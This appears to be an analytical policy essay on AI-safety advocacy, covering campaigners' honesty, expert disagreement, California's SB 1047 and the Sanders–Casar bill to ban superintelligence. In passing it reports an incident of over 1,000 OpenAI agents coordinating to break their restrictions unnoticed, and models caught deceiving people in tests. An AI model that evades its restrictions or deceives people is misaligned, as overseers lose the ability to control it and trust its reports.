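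Alfour answered that he was showing the experts had been wrong, not publishing a full report on the campaign's impact. The head of a French group that does similar work found the total impressive. But Alfour had also criticised people who test AI systems or work at more cautious policy groups, and to support that criticism he needed to show that his method works better than theirs. The first commenter pointed out that the one MP who had given a speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

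All of this is consistent with the British trial. A lawmaker can endorse a statement after one meeting and leave the paperwork to an assistant, whereas a member of the public has to give up an evening to join a protest. A frightening message might therefore work well in a private briefing but badly on a leaflet.

### When experts disagree in public

Alfour shows lawmakers the 2023 extinction statement more often than any other evidence, though he worries that it is getting old and that its signatories have been less outspoken since. Lawmakers can also find experts who reject the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer says that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

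Researchers have studied the effect of such signals on views of climate change. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that people's beliefs about scientific agreement act as a gateway to their other beliefs. They told some Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that humans were causing climate change. These participants raised their estimates of the scientific agreement and became somewhat more convinced, more worried and more supportive of action. A larger experiment in 27 countries, published in 2024, found that the message greatly improved people's estimates but raised belief and worry only slightly, and did not directly increase support for public action.

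If people respond to AI experts in the same way, public disagreement among researchers would make them a little less worried but might hardly change which policies they support. This is an inference from climate change, where scientists agree and campaigners can correct people who think otherwise by saying so. AI researchers disagree about extinction, so a campaigner who implied that they agree would mislead people. An honest message would have to be narrower, such as that 70 percent of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

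Disagreement can also make people more cautious. If half the engineers who inspected a plane said it might crash, few passengers would board it while the engineers argued. How people respond to divided experts on AI depends largely on who they think has the burden of proof. They will see a reason to stop if they think companies must prove that AI is safe, but a reason to wait before acting if they think campaigners must prove that it is dangerous. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that she mainly wants to move the burden of proof onto the companies. If she succeeds, her campaign will need much less agreement among experts.

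People also take cues from one another. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) describes research showing that people misjudge how much climate change matters to others. This can create a "climate of silence", in which people say little and so keep the misunderstanding going. People who think the issue is remote from others' lives worry less about it and support climate policies less. Elmore had a similar experience with AI. She says she first cried about AI safety when she saw polls showing that most people favoured a pause, because she realised that her side was not alone. Campaigners can correct such misjudgments by publicising accurate polls, but a claim like Tegmark's 95 percent could undermine trust in those polls.

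### Whether to say what you hope for

Elmore discussed candour with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (jacobjacob, 2023). Miles saw at least a 20 percent chance that any policy he might campaign for would make things worse, so shouting for one felt "almost dishonest" to him. Elmore replied that audiences understand a slogan like "Pause AI" as a general direction. In her view, listeners learn that AI is dangerous and that they can support a workable response, whatever the details. An organiser of a protest that October had told her he was not sure a pause would be good, but was more confident that campaigning for one was good.

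She had also learned that complicated messages are easily misunderstood. At a protest outside Meta's offices, she asked the company not to release its model weights, the numbers that let anyone run a trained AI system. She thought the message was simple, but many people misunderstood it, and someone online accused her of implying that foreign companies could not build equally powerful models. Miles thinks most technology is good and AGI is a special case. He did not want to add weaker complaints about AI in general because he feared that opponents could answer the weakest one and appear to win.

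Elmore herself hoped that AGI would eventually be built. She expected any pause to end, and thought that people would then build safe AGI, if that is possible, and "capture a lot of that value because we paused". She was willing to acknowledge AI's benefits in a suitable setting, but she put the warning first and did not much mind if her audience came away more aware of the dangers than the benefits.

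An advocate with three minutes to speak has to leave most things out, and omitting a hope is different from denying it. How much the omission matters depends on what the advocate asks for. Someone who signs a petition for a pause has agreed only to a pause, which implies that development may resume. But a volunteer who spends years on what she believes is a campaign against superintelligence could fairly feel cheated if its leaders later helped to end the ban. They should tell her about that hope before she joins. Clara would owe the same honesty to volunteers who think they are working to make superintelligence safe.

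Campaigners who admit this hope may also lose fewer supporters than they fear. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, slightly more Americans wanted superintelligence built once people had confirmed it was safe than wanted it never built. No version of Ben's speech would please both groups, but the honest version expresses the view of the larger group.

Campaigners who talk about nearby harms face a related problem, because their audience may not know why they chose the subject. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people) before it turned to extinction. A critic called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading, saying that deepfakes make fraud easier and let people create pornography of others without their consent, which most people find abhorrent. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the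 group says openly that it may push for measures such as stronger liability for developers both to make AI safer and to increase its influence. A campaigner can honestly support a measure for two reasons if the public one is true and not exaggerated.

Alfour thinks it is dishonest for people who work on AI policy and believe AI could cause extinction to stay silent about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made a milder complaint, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt those companies. In 2023, Elmore suspected that fear of losing job prospects kept many from protesting. Miles granted that some might need to keep their access to the companies, but he thought this sounded like an excuse and urged them to say what they believed.

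In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote openly that he believed the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout" and dismissed his long explanation as "grade A cope". A journalist who later interviewed her had felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding, but began to wonder whether this view was too forgiving. Others who work on AI safety reply that people should do what they are good at, and that campaigners would find it harder to persuade politicians if researchers had not looked for dangerous behaviour and found it.

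Elmore objected to what Carlsmith did, not to what he said, since he had been frank about the danger. But the public also judges a warning by the behavior of the person giving it. Elmore told Miles that people assume anyone who knew of a danger to the whole world would be out in the streets, and that she had been confused when AI safety researchers were not. Listeners may doubt a warning from someone who works for the company it concerns, though experience inside a company can also make a warning more credible. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and Jeffrey Ladish, who now tells strangers in bars and airports that "we might all die", worked at Anthropic. Ladish resigned in 2022 to study how AI can evade human control, and only later decided that the field needed people who could explain the results to the public.

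## Effects on legislation

Campaigners for a pause can leave open what should follow it, but lawmakers have to vote on a specific text. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Researchers who opposed each other over the bill argued mostly about how dangerous AI was and how best to regulate it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, also raises the question of whether anyone should ever build a superintelligence, because its ban has no end date.

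### Researchers on both sides of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon of mass destruction made with a model's help or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have allowed a company that met these requirements to build a superintelligence.

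Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called California's SB 1047 the bare minimum for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies later urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

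Each side cited its own scientists against the other's. Supporters argued that if some of the field's founders thought a catastrophe was plausible, a safety plan was a modest precaution. Opponents argued that the danger was speculative and that the state should not burden an industry because of it. When Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill, she cited Li as California's leading AI academic. This helped Pelosi, who was not an AI expert, oppose a safety bill without seeming to reject science.

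Each side also questioned the other's motives, although a financial interest does not prove a scientist wrong. Li's startup had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. The lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Hendrycks had helped found a company that might have sold safety tests to developers, and he gave up his stake.

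AI companies also disagreed about the bill. Wiener weakened it that August by dropping a proposed new agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from Congress. Both companies wanted to build very powerful AI and make it safe, so a difference in goals does not easily explain their disagreement.

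### What the veto rested on

Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

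He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major disaster before acting. He did not give the split among researchers as a reason, or discuss whether superintelligence would be desirable. Taken literally, his main complaint was an argument for a broader law, which most of the bill's opponents would have opposed even more strongly.

Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025 casts some doubt on his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models and uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It mostly requires them to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Since he accepted a size threshold in 2025, the heavier duties and legal liability in SB 1047 probably mattered more to his decision than his veto message suggested.

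The split among experts may still have influenced the veto. On the same day, Newsom announced that Li would help lead a group advising him on AI safeguards, and its report influenced SB 53. But he had also heard from technology companies, their investors and members of Congress from his own party, and California's economy depends heavily on the industry. The public record doesn't show how much each of these affected his decision. Even if expert disagreement was decisive, it was mainly about risks and remedies rather than whether advanced AI should be built.

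### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The sponsors have given at least three definitions of superintelligence. In a post quoted by Axios, Sanders described "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". The summary that he and Casar published the same day, 3 September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's text covers any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

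The differences affect who can support the ban. Under the definition in Sanders's post, a machine that people could reliably control would not count as superintelligence, so someone who wants a safe superintelligence could support a permanent ban on the uncontrollable kind. The bill's text has no such exception and would ban a system that outperformed people at most tasks even if engineers had proved that it would always obey.

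The sponsors' arguments are mostly about control, so the bill goes further than the reasons they give for it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got access to the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to this. The bill's temporary pause resembles those conditional promises, but its permanent ban goes beyond them.

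The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold and, by outside estimates, about half the amount used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call.

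The length of the pause would therefore depend on who ran the government. A president who wanted AI to advance could staff the department quickly and write weak rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders could prolong the pause for years. The same clause could satisfy both people who regard a pause as a short delay and people who hope it never ends.

Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests. Unless the department set a high threshold for these characteristics, the ban could affect AI that is far from superintelligent.

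| | SB 1047 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | At least 10²⁵ operations for the pause; any superintelligence for the ban |
| Main demand | Take precautions while building | Stop, then apply for permission; never build superintelligence |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits and civil fines | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
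| Duration | No pause or ban | Temporary pause, permanent ban |

A corporate death penalty normally means the state dissolves a company or revokes its right to do business. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

### Employees who support the bill

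Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who backed the bill, said that banning superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Given that timeframe, he might want Congress to repeal the ban in 2050, for example, if researchers had solved alignment by then, but the bill makes no provision for ending it.

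A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, but a ban's design affects which side would have to win a new vote. If a ban expires when certain conditions hold, opponents of superintelligence would need a vote to keep the ban in place. The Sanders–Casar bill would instead require people who wanted to build superintelligence to win a vote for repeal, probably against opposition from a department whose job was to prevent them from building it.

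Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, told Cappelletti that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His objection is to the risk, so better odds might remove it. Neither man's statement shows that he would reject a safe superintelligence, and any hope of building one later did not stop either from endorsing the bill.

Many more employees have signed a more modest request. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a July letter from workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who wanted the government to have the means to slow AI down if necessary. People could sign it whether they hope to build superintelligence next year or hope nobody ever builds it.

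### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their plan. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake, given the pressure on the companies, whose researchers continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone, an objection that would still apply if the estimated risk were lower.

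Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought the industry was sometimes excessively paranoid about China, and that companies used this to justify pushing ahead.

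Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Common Dreams, he also said that the risk from present models was low. He stayed in his job, so he and Coxon could agree on the danger but disagree about whether to keep working at a company that adds to it.

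Other researchers who spoke up that week had different worries. Alex Turner, who had once called proposals for a pause a panicked response, left Google DeepMind in June. He said Coxon was right that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI saw several ways for AI to go badly and thought no single company or country could solve the problem. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, formerly of Google DeepMind, was most concerned that AI companies were concentrating power in their own hands.

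Sanders cited these warnings as evidence that the government had to intervene. The warnings do support intervention, but Hubinger, Turner, Wolfe and Schwarz did not ask for a permanent ban in the remarks available to him. People worried about concentrated power might prefer to break up the companies, and those worried about a race might want a treaty. The sponsors had announced the bill before the resignation, so the resignation cannot have prompted it, but it gave them a witness from inside the industry.

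### How others responded

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, was one safety organisation that withheld its support. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. His reply does not show whether he objected to the ban's permanence, the pause, the prison terms or acting before China did. Only an objection to the ban's permanence would clearly concern whether advanced AI should ever be built.

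ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, opposed the bill outright (ITIF 2026). It argued that advanced AI already brings tangible benefits while the worst risks remain speculative, that safety research should proceed alongside development, and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage. It wanted the United States to lead in AI and make it safer. Most of these arguments concern what a ban would achieve and what harm it would do. A person who accepted ITIF's view of the benefits but put the risk of extinction at 25 percent might well support the bill.

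By then, the heads of the main AI companies were also asking for rules. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. But someone can want guardrails and still oppose this bill, for instance by insisting on an international agreement first.

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a much milder alternative, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Under the bill, a federal agency would publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. Companies could ignore these standards, and lawmakers could support them whatever they think of superintelligence.

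The Sanders–Casar bill had no number when its sponsors presented it on 23 September, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Party control, money, China and the president

When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats and their allies had 47. Even if all 47 had supported the ban, it would have needed 13 Republican votes. Overriding a veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 20 Republican senators. Agreement among researchers about the distant future would not have secured those votes by itself.

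Republican politicians are more of an obstacle than Republican voters, 63 percent of whom supported the proposal in the Data for Progress poll. A Republican senator may still see little reason to defy a president from the same party over an issue that decides few elections. Trump will be able to veto the next Congress's bills whichever party controls it.

In September the president described AI to the United Nations as a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" it. He later softened his tone, saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks after that, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).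 He could sign a bill like Gottheimer and Lawler's without contradicting himself, but not a ban on superintelligence.

Trump's position rests partly on wanting superintelligence, which he treats as a prize. But competition with China also persuades people who would rather nobody built it. If they expect China to continue regardless, an American ban may seem to change only who builds it first. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and his bill directs the government to seek agreements and use export controls. However, Reagan's treaty required both countries to destroy missiles, while the American pause would begin before China had agreed to anything. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, asked only for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

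Industry money can block a bill without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, announced in 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. A politician who watched that campaign could agree with a similar bill and still decide not to sponsor it. Companies may also spend more to fight a ban than a reporting rule, because a ban threatens much more of their business.

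### Whether a mass movement would help

Anton Leicht and PauseAI draw opposite lessons from obstacles like these. Leicht opposes building a mass movement because he fears it would squander officials' trust in safety experts and be hard for the safety community to control. If opposition to AI became a partisan cause, Republican lawmakers would also have a new reason to vote against modest bills.

PauseAI thinks expert advice is too weak without voters behind it. Companies can hire experts and lobbyists, but they cannot easily imitate constituents who will vote on the issue. A treaty would also need such voters in several countries.

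The history of SB 1047 partly supports both sides. Its supporters relied mostly on expert authority and careful drafting, and they got a demanding bill through the legislature of the industry's home state, which suggests that Leicht's approach can work. Governor Newsom, who had little to fear from angry voters, then vetoed it, as PauseAI would expect. By September 2026 he was speeding up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti reports that other possible presidential candidates were also hurrying to publish plans, which would make sense if public concern had begun to affect politicians.

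William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate campaign Sunrise Movement, won the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Michigan partly by appealing to people's fears about data centres, Common Dreams reports. He wants to pause both AI development and the building of data centres, and he considers even a 5 percent chance of certain disasters too high, though he also thinks AI could be tremendously beneficial. Local anger can therefore help a candidate who supports a pause, but his nomination doesn't show that his voters care about superintelligence or that he would vote to ban it permanently.

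Experiments have tested a narrower part of the dispute, whether radicals hurt moderates in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, published in 2022 by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had a radical agenda.

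Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. A radical agenda alone had no such effect. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more reasonable, but a bill to ban superintelligence would by itself do little to increase support for advocates of milder rules.

A field study of British climate protests had a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found in 2020 that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them. Radicals may therefore help a moderate organisation while damaging the wider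 cause.

None of these studies was about AI or measured whether a law passed. In the 2022 experiments, participants read about two clearly separate groups, but opponents of AI regulation have a strong incentive to present moderate and radical groups as one. An experiment on AI could describe PauseAI to all participants, vary what they learn about Stop AI, and then ask which bills they would support. Legislators may also respond differently from voters, because they bargain. A senator who dislikes the ban might accept mandatory audits to prevent it, even if no voter's opinion of audits had changed.

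### How to tell whether disagreement over ends changed an outcome

A vote on a rewritten bill would give the clearest evidence of how disagreement over whether advanced AI should be built affects legislation. Suppose the sponsors replaced the permanent ban with the conditional one from the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and changed nothing else. If Senate support rose from 46 votes to 52, the disagreement would have reduced support for the original bill by six votes but not changed the result, because both versions would fall short of the 60 votes needed. If support rose from 56 to 61, the disagreement would have decided the outcome. Even then, interviewers would have to ask the five new supporters why they had changed their votes, since a senator might prefer a temporary ban only because it seems easier to defend to voters.

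Legislators can vote for milder bills, such as voluntary standards for AI agents, without deciding whether superintelligence is desirable. If Congress passed those standards but rejected the ban, disagreement over that question might be one reason, along with cost, China and industry opposition. If it passed neither, a more general obstacle would be the more likely cause. Cappelletti reports that Congress has struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules, which is consistent with a more general obstacle.

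Records of who refused to help, and why, would matter as much as votes. If Steinhauser's group or the employees who signed the July letter said they would endorse the same bill without the word "permanently", their refusal would be a measurable result of disagreement over whether advanced AI should be built. If they would still not endorse it, the pause, the penalties or the lack of an agreement with China would better explain their refusal.
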